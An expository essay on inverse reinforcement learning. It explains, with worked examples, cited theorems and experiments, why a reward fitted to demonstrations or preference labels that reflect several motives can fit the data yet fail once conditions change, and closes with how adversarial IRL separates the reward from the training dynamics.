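# Why rewards learned from demonstrations with several motives are brittle

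## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and what it means to have several motives

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each thing an agent might do in each situation, and the goal of IRL is to find one under which the observed behaviour is the best available, or close to it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. The demonstrator is the person, animal or program whose behaviour is observed.

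Engineers took up IRL because many rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, yet few drivers could state how much each of these matters relative to the others. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. Abbeel and Ng's second reason was that the field of reinforcement learning treats the reward as the most "robust, and transferable definition of the task". On that view, a reward learned in one town should work in the next. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) makes the more cautious claim that a learned reward remains a useful basis when the new problem differs mildly from the old one.

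That expectation can fail when the demonstrator had several motives. A motive is one thing the behaviour serves, with its own reward function or its own limit. A blended reward, which is a single function fitted to all of the behaviour, can reproduce the recorded behaviour and still make a machine act very badly once something changes.

### A courier's decision problem

Suppose a bicycle courier wants to arrive early and keep clear of pedestrians. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has states (where the courier is, and anything else relevant at that moment), actions (which way to turn) and dynamics, which give the probability of each next state after an action in a state. For example, turning left usually leads into the next street but sometimes into a queue of vans. The reward R(s, a, s′) is the number earned for taking action a in state s and landing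 in s′. A discount γ, usually just below 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The sum of discounted rewards along a trip is its return. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Rewards in this literature often depend on features, which are measurable properties of a state or action. Suppose the courier loses 1 point per minute and w points per crowded block, and the trip is short enough that we can ignore the discount. The high street takes 10 minutes and passes 5 crowded blocks, for a return of −10 − 5w. The ring road takes 15 minutes and passes none, for a return of −15. The courier takes the ring road.

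### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

We can infer from this choice only that w is greater than 1. Weights of 1.2 and 4 both explain it. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, in a degenerate way, because every route is then equally good. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell named this degeneracy as a key issue when they set out the IRL problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). More data of the same kind will not remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), worked out how much remains with unlimited data. If two rewards induce exactly the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can separate them.

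Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Potential shaping is also harmless, though less obviously so. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. For the courier, Φ might be minus the distance still to go, which rewards progress towards the destination and penalises moving away from it. When these additions are discounted and summed over a trip of T steps, all the terms cancel except γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and the discount is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows, and the second depends only on where the courier started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

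Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this, and they also proved a converse: any change other than shaping and positive rescaling may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes something further about the environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, accordingly count two rewards as equivalent when

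R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with λ > 0.

Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies under all dynamics and all starting points.

The weights 1.2 and 4 are not equivalent in this sense, although they agree in a town with two roads. Suppose the city opens a canal path that takes 12 minutes and passes 2 crowded blocks. With w = 1.2 the path totals 14.4 points, which is better than the ring road; with w = 4 it totals 20, which is worse. Skalse and colleagues give the general rule that ambiguity does no harm as long as every reward compatible with the data leads to the same result in the intended use. Either weight is good enough to reproduce the courier's old route, but that route doesn't provide enough information for planning in a changed town.

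### Maximum-entropy IRL

A method that has to return one reward needs some way to choose among the candidates. The most influential answer comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the demonstrator is imperfect in a particular way: trips become exponentially more likely as their return rises. Write f(ζ) for the feature totals along a trip ζ and θ for the reward weights, so that the return is θ·f(ζ). Then

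P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up the exponentials over all possible trips, so that the probabilities sum to one. Among all the distributions over trips that have the right average features, this is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it commits itself to nothing beyond those averages.

Fitting means choosing the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. The average log-probability of the data is θ·f̃ − log Z(θ), where f̃ is the average feature total of the demonstrations. Its gradient is f̃ minus the average feature total that the model predicts. The two are equal at the best fit, which is why people describe the method as feature matching. The demonstrations enter the formula only through f̃, so two sets of trips over the same roads and between the same points give the same reward if their average feature totals match, even if the trips are very different.

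Suppose the courier in the two-road example takes the ring road on nine trips out of ten. With the penalty per minute fixed at 1 point, the model matches this only if the ring road is nine times as likely as the high street, so the returns must differ by ln 9, about 2.2. That gives w ≈ 1.44, and predicted and observed trips then both average half a crowded block. The occasional lapses determine a weight that perfect consistency would have left undetermined, but only on the assumption that lapses follow the exponential rule. If the courier never took the high street, the fitted weight would grow without limit unless large weights were penalised.

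The all-zero reward is now ruled out, since it would make both roads equally likely. Shaping still can't be ruled out, because it adds the same amount to every trip between the same two points, and that amount cancels against Z(θ). Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace one kind of brittleness to this remaining ambiguity, because shaping that the learner has included in a reward on states and actions can become harmful when the dynamics change.

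Ziebart and colleagues handled chance events on the road only approximately. In a later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected future return, which includes a bonus for keeping choices random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

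Abbeel and Ng showed that if a policy's expected feature totals lie within ε of the demonstrator's, its expected return lies within ε of the demonstrator's under every linear reward whose weights have length at most 1. These rewards include the unknown true reward, if it is linear in the chosen features. A machine can therefore perform about as well as the demonstrator without recovering the demonstrator's reward, and Abbeel and Ng note that their algorithm need not recover it. But the guarantee covers only the policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place. It does not cover a new policy produced by optimising the learned reward in a different environment.

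The main test in the 2008 paper also used the same road network and the same body of data for training and testing. Ziebart and colleagues collected more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted one set of weights to the training trips. On withheld trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route, which is a good fit under those conditions.

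### Four ways to have several motives

According to the paper, the taxi drivers were balancing time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs. Whether one reward can describe such people depends on how the motives combine.

In the simplest case, each motive i has its own reward R_i, and the demonstrator always acts on the sum of w_i R_i with the same weights. A weighted sum is then the correct model, so using a blended reward is not in itself a mistake. The fitted weights may still be wrong, as the courier's may be, but that would be due to inadequate evidence, and the same problem could arise just as easily with a single motive.

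Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that one reward on states and actions can rank all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards only when a linear weighting of those rewards also produces that order. Matching the whole order is a demanding standard, which follows from their definition of a task as a ranking of all policies from best to worst. They defend it by arguing that a learning algorithm rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies correctly as well.

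But the motives often differ between people or between episodes. One courier hurries while another dawdles, and the same courier rides differently with hot food than with letters. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated example on a grid of terrain tiles in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. One demonstrator prefers to walk on grass, another on rock, and the learner receives ten trajectories from each, shuffled and without labels. Because each demonstrator has their own weights, no single true set of weights lies behind the pooled demonstrations. Ziebart and colleagues fitted what they called the drivers' "collective utility function", which is a reasonable summary of 25 people if they want roughly the same things, but otherwise may not describe any of them.

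Motives can also switch within an episode, as when the courier races to the door and then rides back at leisure. If the state records what caused the switch (whether the parcel is still in the bag), a single reward can depend on it. If the cause is hidden, such as fatigue or a change of mind, a reward that stays fixed over the episode cannot represent the switch. *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025) addresses a related problem in honeybees choosing between the arms of a Y-shaped maze. It imitates the bees by combining several decision policies with a fixed, short memory, but it concerns decision rules rather than motives, so it supports the point only indirectly. In a clearer example from Skalse and Abate, each action adds to one of two running totals, and the agent wants the smaller total to be as large as possible. What it should do next depends on what it has collected so far, and a reward on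 the current state and action cannot take that into account unless the state includes the totals.

The last possibility is that the courier pursues one aim within a limit. Such a courier accepts at most one crowded block per trip and takes the fastest route within that limit. On the original two roads, this courier behaves exactly like one with w = 4. But if roadworks slow the ring road to 35 minutes, the weighted reward is −30 for the high street and −35 for the ring road. A courier maximising that reward rides through the crowd, while the courier with a limit stays on the ring road. Raising w only increases the delay needed to cause the switch, because for any finite w, a long enough delay gives the high street the higher reward.

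Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding result for limits on expected return. No single reward reproduces the ranking "first reach the threshold on one motive, then maximise the other", unless the two motives rank policies identically or the threshold makes no difference because no policy exceeds it or every policy meets it. Their proof keeps the dynamics fixed, so the mismatch exists even when the environment does not change. They also show that, for any deterministic policy that does not vary over time, some reward makes that policy optimal. The mismatch can therefore go unnoticed, because a reward can reproduce the demonstrated behaviour exactly and still rank other policies wrongly.

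### What "brittle" means

A learned reward is brittle when it fits the demonstrations but leads to bad behaviour after a change in the conditions under which the learner fitted it. Behaviour is bad if it serves the demonstrator's own motives poorly. Pooled demonstrations have no single true reward, so the standard for them has to be the motive at work in the episode concerned. Shah and colleagues use the word in much the same way when they write that closely matching an expert can make a reward "brittle to small changes", though they use this claim to motivate their work and do not test it.

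The relevant change may be in the dynamics, as with the roadworks, or in which states the agent can reach. In an example of the second kind from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. As long as A is available, the agent goes to A and its behaviour does not reveal the error. If A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

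A change in the correlations between features can cause the same failure. If every crowded block in the training data also had cobbles, a penalty on cobbles fits the data as well as a penalty on crowds, but the two give different predictions once the courier's firm expands into a district with smooth, busy pavements. The mix of motives can also change while the streets stay the same. A reward fitted to nine cautious couriers and one reckless one reflects that ratio, so there is no particular reason to expect it to be right for a firm that employs five of each.

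## What one reward becomes when it is fitted to several motives

Because maximum-entropy IRL matches average feature totals, it is easy to work out what it does with pooled demonstrations. Suppose they come from several groups who want different things. Group i supplies a share p_i of the data and has average feature totals f̃_i, while E_θ[f] is the average that the model predicts with weights θ. The gradient for the whole pool is

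Σ p_i (f̃_i − E_θ[f]) = Σ p_i f̃_i − E_θ[f].

At the best fit the right-hand side is zero, so the model reproduces the average over all the groups, but the separate terms on the left need not be zero. If one group's demonstrations are best fit by a higher weight on some feature and another group's by a lower one, the fitted weight is the one at which the two errors cancel, and it may describe neither group.

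The averaging remains when a neural network replaces the linear weights. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) derives the gradient for a model with K rewards, each computed by a deep network. For each reward, the gradient contains a demonstration's state visits minus the visits the model expects, multiplied by the probability that the demonstration came from that reward. With K = 1, this probability is 1 for every demonstration, so they all enter the same average. A network flexible enough to give each state its own value would match how often the pooled demonstrations visit each state.

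### An illustration with four options

In this invented example, people choose among three options, each scored on two features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.6). Half the people value only the first feature and half value only the second. Everyone follows the exponential choice rule with a weight of about 5.48 on the feature they value. Someone who values the first feature picks A about 89.6% of the time, C 10.0% and B 0.4%. For the other half, the percentages for A and B are swapped. A learner who sees only the pooled choices sees 45% A, 45% B and 10% C.

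The pooled average on each feature is 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.51, but each person in the pool averages about 0.96 on the feature they value and 0.06 on the other.

A single linear reward fitted to these data gives both features the same weight w, because the data are symmetric. A and B are then worth w each, and C is worth 1.2w. A must be 4.5 times as likely as C, so w − 1.2w = ln 4.5, which gives w ≈ −7.5. This reward reproduces the pooled choices exactly, and it would also pass a test on further choices from the same people. But it penalises both of the things that people wanted. C has a higher total score than A or B, so with equal weights, C can be rare only if a higher total lowers the reward.

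Suppose someone adds a fourth option, D = (0, 0), which serves neither motive. The actual people would choose it about 0.4% of the time. The fitted reward assigns 0 to D, about −7.5 to A and B, and about −9.0 to C. With these values, the exponential rule selects D more than 99% of the time, and a machine that maximised the reward would select it every time.

D can still get most of the choices when the two groups are unequal in size. If 90% of the people value the first feature and 10% the second, the best-fitting weights are about −4.0 and −6.1, and D gets about 98% of the choices. At 99 to 1, the weight on the first feature is positive, but D still gets about 12%.

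The position of C matters much more. If C were (0.4, 0.4), its total score would be lower than A's or B's, the weights would be about +13, and the model would almost never choose D. So blending two motives does not always reverse them. The reversal in this example requires a compromise that has a high total score but that few people choose, because each of them has a better option.

### More flexible rewards

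Giving each option its own value, instead of using a linear reward, would fit the data perfectly but leave the prediction for D arbitrary. A and B would each get a value ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 higher than C's. D never appeared in the data, so its value has no effect on the fit. If the learner sets C and D to zero, it predicts that D will get 9% of the choices, but if it sets A, B and D to zero, it predicts 31%. Both versions fit the original choices equally well, and their predictions differ only because the learner set different options to zero.

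A moderately flexible reward has the same problem. Suppose the learner adds one feature to the linear reward, the product of the two scores, which is 0.36 for C and zero for the other options. Any weight w on the original features now fits exactly, as long as the weight on the product compensates. With w = 5 the model avoids D, and with w = −5 it prefers D. The linear reward gave a definite answer about D only because its form allowed no other.

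Giving each option a separate value can fail even when no new option is added. If A is withdrawn, B remains 4.5 times as likely as C under the exponential rule, because the ratio between the probabilities of two options does not depend on what else is available. The model therefore predicts that C gets 18% of the choices, but the actual figure is 53%. Almost everyone who wanted A switches to C, which still gives them some of what they value. One set of values for the whole pool can't represent this, because the right prediction depends on who wanted A.

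Fitting a separate reward to each half of the people would give the right answer in both cases, but if the choices are unlabelled, the learner would first have to find out who belongs to which half.

### What a single reward cannot express

In the example, each person's motive could be written as a reward, and the problem came from pooling them. But some motives cannot be written as one reward on states and actions, even for a single demonstrator with unlimited data.

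Strict priorities are one such case. Suppose a courier wants as few crowded blocks as possible, and cares about time only to break ties. If the only routes are the high street (10 minutes, 5 crowded blocks) and the ring road (15 minutes, none), any penalty w above 1 minute per crowded block reproduces this priority, because saving time always means meeting more crowds. Now add a back lane that takes 25 minutes and has no crowds. The courier ranks "always take the lane" above "take the ring road, but take the high street on a fraction p of trips", because the second policy sometimes meets crowds. The expected returns are −25 for the lane and −(15 − 5p) − 5pw for the mixture, so the weighted reward ranks them in the same order only if w > 1 + 2/p. For one trip in a thousand, w must exceed 2,001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no finite w ranks every pair of policies correctly.

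In their work on Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, Skalse and Abate prove that this happens whenever at least two of the ranked motives have rewards that are not trivial, equivalent or opposite. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, and opposite rewards rank the policies in reverse order. Time and crowds are opposite in the town with two roads, so a finite penalty was enough there. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for a demonstrator who ranks policies by how many targets they reach, provided there is at least one target that some policies reach and others miss.

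In practice a large penalty may be good enough. In the town with three routes, any w above 1 makes the ring road optimal, as the courier wishes, and the errors are in how the reward ranks imperfect policies. Skalse and Abate leave open how much return is lost when a single reward approximates a goal it cannot express, so no general bound is available.

Adding information to the state fixes some cases that depend on history, such as a switch of motive with a known cause. For the agent that cares about the smaller of two running totals, the state can include both totals, and a reward given at the end of the episode can then equal the smaller one. Skalse and Abate mention a formal version of this idea, the reward machine, which attaches a small automaton to the reward function. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) takes a related approach with K rewards. Each step follows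 one of them, and a function that may use memory of earlier steps gives the probability of each.

These repairs require the designer to know which parts of the history matter, and the same number of demonstrations must cover more states. The proofs about priorities and about limits on expected return still apply, because they hold for any finite set of states, including an enlarged one. For instance, a reward at the end of an episode can favor policies that make the smaller total large on average, but it can't in general rank policies by the smaller of their two expected totals.

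A motive can also concern what remains possible. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be able to return to the start. They call such goals modal, and prove that for any given dynamics some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly. For example, it could penalise each state from which there is no way back. But no ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly under all dynamics, unless the goal's dependence on the dynamics makes no real difference. A learned reward can therefore be brittle even with a single demonstrator. Suppose a courier avoids dead ends. A reward that penalises today's dead-end streets fits the demonstrations perfectly, but is wrong once the city opens one of those streets at the far end and closes off another.

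Risk aversion poses a similar problem. Many people would take 5 points for certain over an even chance of 11 points or nothing. Ordinary decision theory represents this preference by giving each extra point less value than the last. Skalse and Abate show that, for a discount of at least 0.5, any reward that ranks all conceivable trajectories in the original order must give returns equal to the original returns multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so the value of extra points cannot diminish. They note that exceptions can exist among only the trajectories possible in a particular environment, but the resulting reward would no longer give the same behaviour elsewhere.

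### When the learner's model of the demonstrator is wrong

Every IRL method assumes a rule by which a reward leads to behaviour. People do not follow any of the standard rules exactly, so it matters which errors in the rule are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) defines a harmless error. The demonstrator has a true reward R* and behaves according to a rule g. The learner assumes a rule f and settles on a reward R_h that would produce the observed behaviour under f, so f(R_h) = g(R*). The error is harmless if R_h is always equivalent to R*. Equivalence can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order.

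Under one standard rule, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action in a state is proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)), where Q*(s, a) is the best expected return available after taking action a in state s, and β determines how consistently the demonstrator picks the better actions. A learner that assumes the wrong β still recovers the correct ranking of all policies. If it needs only the optimal policies, it can tolerate much larger errors, as long as the demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often in every state.

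The other rules tolerate less misspecification. A learner that assumes maximum causal entropy recovers the ranking of all policies if its only mistake is the weight on randomness. One that assumes perfect optimality has no guarantee under any misspecification.

These results assume that the data come from one true reward, so they do not apply directly to pooled demonstrations. If the target were instead the average of the people's own rewards, C would be the best option in the earlier example, with an average reward of 0.6 against 0.5 for A and B, but the pool chooses C least often. The pool therefore violates the condition that makes errors in the Boltzmann rule harmless.

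Errors about the discount or the dynamics are harmful under all three rules. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies alike. They proved that if the assumed discount or the assumed dynamics are wrong by any amount, however small, none of the standard rules can guarantee a distance below 0.5. This result overturned their expectation in the 2022 paper that such small errors would at least lead to a similar ranking of policies.

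The reason is easiest to see for the discount. Suppose the learner assumes 0.99 and the demonstrator's discount is really 0.98. Under the learner's assumption, adding 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward is harmless potential shaping, so the demonstrations can't rule it out. But this term equals 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is harmless under the true discount, plus 0.01Φ(s′), which isn't. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, every arrival there adds a spurious 10 points to the reward. Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a small error in the discount can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the reward.

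For example, the assumed dynamics might have a left turn lead into the next street with probability 0.9 and into a queue of vans with probability 0.1. Adding 1 point to the reward for the first outcome and subtracting 9 from the reward for the second leaves the turn's expected reward unchanged, so behaviour can't show whether the reward includes this change. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the same change lowers the expected reward by 1 point, and a change a thousand times larger lowers it by 1,000.

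Small errors in the observed behaviour can also lead to large errors in the reward. Under the Boltzmann rule, a tiny reward and its negative both produce nearly random behaviour, so their demonstrations look almost the same. Yet the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this result for any rule under which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. A learner who estimates the demonstrator's behaviour from a finite sample always has some error in that estimate.

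These worst-case results show that some rewards would break the guarantee, not that a learner will typically return one. A learner that considers only a restricted set of rewards may avoid such rewards. For example, the 2022 paper points out that a wrong discount does no harm if the reward function is known to reward only a single transition, since the discount then doesn't affect which policies are optimal. But a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the results on the discount and the dynamics and says they are likely to hold for most models of behaviour. A wrong discount is also a practical concern, because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary fairly widely.

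This means there is no general guarantee even in the easiest case, where a single person with several motives always acts on the same weighted sum of them. Pooling adds another source of error to a method that tolerates little error.

### Experiments with too few and too many motives

Bighashdel and colleagues tested what happens when a learner assumes the wrong number of motives. Their simulated world was a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each containing an object randomly given one of two colours. The reward in a cell depended on whether four, five or some other number of neighbouring cells had the first colour. Each motive assigned +5, 0 and −10 to these three cases in a different order, so there were six possible motives. Moves went in a random direction 30% of the time.

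The learner received 16 unlabelled demonstrations for each motive, each 8 steps long. The true number of motives ranged from one to six. Two versions of the method assumed a fixed number, either 2 or 5, and two others inferred it from the data. Bighashdel and colleagues ran each experiment in six random worlds and measured the true return lost by following the policy from the learned reward instead of the demonstrator's optimal policy. They also measured this loss when they used the learned rewards in newly randomised worlds.

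Assuming too few or too many motives increased the loss, in both the original worlds and the new ones. The versions that inferred the number were less sensitive to the true number of motives. In a further experiment with three true motives, the researchers varied a parameter that controls how readily the method adds another motive. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best. The loss was larger below that range, where the method inferred fewer motives, and above it, where the method inferred more.

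The motives in this world conflict about as sharply as they could. Bighashdel and colleagues used three of them in most comparisons, and the average of those three rewards is −5/3 in every cell, so it favors no cell over another. A single reward could hardly serve all three motives here, although a pooled fit does not average the rewards directly. Demonstrators whose aims overlap would presumably lose less by sharing one reward.

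The experiment is also only indirect evidence about a fully blended reward, since the fixed versions assumed 2 or 5 motives and never 1. When six motives were present and the method assumed two, each reward had to cover three motives on average, so the motives were partly blended. The experiment also suggests that assuming too many motives can hurt, plausibly because splitting 16 short demonstrations among five rewards leaves little data for each. The world was small and discrete, as is common in this work. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes the restriction to discrete states as a limitation of most methods for multiple intentions.

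Demonstrators with the same motive can still behave differently. In *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021) studied demonstrators who all have the same reward but reach it in different ways. In their main path-planning task, a walker takes five steps of length 1. Each good step moves the walker 0.8 forward and 0.6 either up or down, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally good paths.

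A common kind of policy describes one typical path with some random variation around it. Fitting such a policy by maximum likelihood averages the good paths, and the average of up and down is straight ahead. The walker's first step therefore takes it 1 unit forward, which is 0.2 past the line where it should be. The task allows a standard deviation of only about 0.03, so the policy is poor even though every demonstration was good and there was only one motive.

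Freymuth and colleagues trained two methods on 8,000 demonstrations of this task, using policies that could represent up to 10 paths. They then used the learned rewards to train new policies that could represent up to 25. The first method, adapted from adversarial IRL, trains a reward to distinguish demonstrations from the current policy's behaviour. New policies trained on this reward were mostly limited to paths that the original policy had already found. The second method, V-IRL, builds its reward as a sum of successive corrections. New policies trained on this reward also found paths that the original policy had missed. In five trials, V-IRL's reward gave high values to the centres of all 32 good paths compared with 100 random walks. Freymuth and colleagues suspect that V-IRL does better because it makes more effective use of a rough estimate of the demonstrations' density.

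They argue that such a reward would remain useful if some paths were blocked, because it would still assign high values to the others. That seems likely, but they did not test it by blocking any paths. The study is mainly useful as a contrast to cases where demonstrators have several motives. When different paths serve one motive, a sufficiently flexible single reward is the correct model, and splitting the demonstrations by path would treat that motive as 32 separate motives.

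### Preference labels from people with different aims

Many systems learn a reward from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two alternatives, such as two chatbot responses, and says which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward to these labels and then train a model on it. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers a to b with probability exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))), where u(a) is the value of a.

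In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examined what happens when the labels depend on hidden context, which is information the reward model does not receive, such as who gave the label or which criterion that person was asked to apply. They proved that the learned values rank the alternatives by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an alternative wins against one drawn at random from the whole set. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each alternative any value.

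The reason is much like the averaging in maximum-entropy IRL. At the best fit (ignoring a small penalty on large values), the model predicts as many wins for each alternative as the pooled labels contain. Predicted wins increase with an alternative's value, so the alternative with more observed wins gets the higher value.

In the example with four options, labels happen to work better than choices. Suppose each person always prefers the option that scores higher on the feature they value, and splits ties evenly. Among A, B and C, every comparison comes out at 50%, so the three options get equal values. When D is added, C beats it in every comparison, while A and B each beat it in only 75%. C therefore ranks first and D last, which matches the order of the average scores. But C moves ahead of A and B only because D was added to the comparisons.

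A reward learned from preference labels can be badly wrong when a minority of users cares much more than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The low-income users need that information to work out how to afford college. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users gain 1 point from the other content only, while 20% gain 10 points from the grant information only. The grant information is worth 2 points on average and the other content 0.8, but the other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so the learned reward ranks it higher.

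The labels record which alternative a person prefers, but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people could report their values as numbers, least-squares regression would converge to the average value and favour the grant information. They also point out that people who know how the system combines labels have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the result.

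For their experiment on real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic whose labels reflect two motives. One subset compares chatbot responses for helpfulness and another compares them for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the combined data has no information about which criterion applied to a given label. The researchers estimated a distribution of possible values for each response rather than a single value, which exposed cases where the two criteria conflicted. They then lowered the scores of responses whose value was uncertain. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a chatbot ignore its safety training, and they often work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. Lowering the uncertain scores considerably reduced how often the model preferred responses that complied with them.

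## How the learned reward absorbs the dynamics of the training environment

A learned reward can also go wrong because it contains facts about the environment where the demonstrations took place. This can happen even with one demonstrator who has one motive, so that case is the easiest place to start.

### A building with two doors

Suppose an agent starts in a room with two doors. The left door leads to a corridor X, which leads to the goal, where the agent earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. The right door leads to a dead end with no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the goal has a value of 1, X has a value of 0.9, and the starting room has a value of 0.81 because the reward is two steps away. The dead end has a value of 0.

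The true reward, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, explains why a demonstrator goes left. The advantage also explains this choice. It scores each action by how much return the agent loses compared with the best action. Going left scores 0 because it loses nothing, while going right scores −0.81. Every later move scores 0 because the agent has no further choices. An agent trained on either reward goes left.

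If the doors are swapped, the right door leads to X and the left door leads to the dead end. With the reward at the goal, the agent goes right and gets a return of 0.81. The advantage from the old building still assigns 0 to going left and −0.81 to going right, so with that as its reward the agent goes left and gets a true return of 0.

The advantage is an instance of potential shaping, with Φ equal to the value of each state. This may seem to contradict the earlier result that shaping is safe under all dynamics. But that result concerns γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the state that the agent actually reaches. A shaped reward that takes s′ as an input gives the right scores after the swap: −0.81 for left, which now leads to the dead end, and 0 for right. A reward on states and actions has no such input. If T(s, a) is the state that action a leads to, the shaped reward has to be

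r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s),

which has the training dynamics built into it. Under new dynamics T′, it equals a correctly shaped reward plus an error of γ[Φ(T(s, a)) − Φ(T′(s, a))]. In the example the error is +0.81 for left and −0.81 for right, which is enough to reverse the choice. As long as the doors stay where they are, the two versions give the same number at every step, so the demonstrations can't show which one the learner has found.

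Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all dynamics in the set. The reward at the goal is disentangled with respect to both arrangements of the doors, but the advantage is not.

### Adversarial IRL

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial IRL (AIRL) to find disentangled rewards. The algorithm runs its current policy and records what happens. It then trains a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given step came from the demonstrator rather than the policy. Finally, it updates the policy so that its steps look more like the demonstrator's, and repeats the process.

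In the basic version the discriminator has the form

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a|s)).

The policy π is known, so the discriminator only has to learn f. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a|s). The first term is the learned reward, and the second is a bonus for keeping choices random, as in maximum causal entropy IRL.

At the training optimum, the policy matches the demonstrator and the discriminator D outputs ½ everywhere, so f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. If the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy rule, this equals the advantage, with the bonus for randomness included in the return. In the building with two doors, such a demonstrator goes left about 69% of the time, so f is about −0.37 for left and −1.18 for right. The gap is still 0.81, and the reward fails in the same way after the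 swap.

To avoid this, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

Here g is the reward term and h is the shaping term. Because g depends only on the state, it can't record which action the demonstrator preferred. The shaping term has to account for that preference, through the value of the state that each action leads to. After training, the designer keeps g and throws h away. Fu and colleagues proved that, under deterministic dynamics and some further conditions, g equals the true reward plus a constant at the optimum, and h equals the value function plus a constant. (The constant in g is harmless if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts.)

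One of the conditions is that the true reward depends only on the state. Another, the decomposability condition, is that the environment's dynamics link every state to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The building with two doors does not satisfy this condition. The starting room links X to the dead end, but nothing links the goal to any other state, so g could also be 0.9 in X and 0 everywhere else, with h adjusted to match. This reward still leads to the right behavior after the swap. But if someone adds a third door that leads straight to the goal, an agent trained on this reward still takes the longer route through X, for a true return of 0.81 instead of 0.9. If the agent can also wait in place, the condition holds, because X is linked to the goal and the starting room to X. Intuitively,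 waiting removes the ambiguity because an agent that earned its reward in X would stay there, so a demonstrator who moves on must want something else.

Fu and colleagues proved two theorems about state-only rewards, both assuming that the true reward depends only on the state. According to the first, if the dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition and the learner finds a state-only reward that gives the optimal policy in training, that reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The proof starts from the fact that the learned reward can differ from the true one only by a shaping term. Because both rewards depend only on the state, this term must be the same whichever action the agent takes. All the states that can follow a given state must then have the same potential. The decomposability condition links all states through chains of shared predecessors, so the potential is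 the same in every state.

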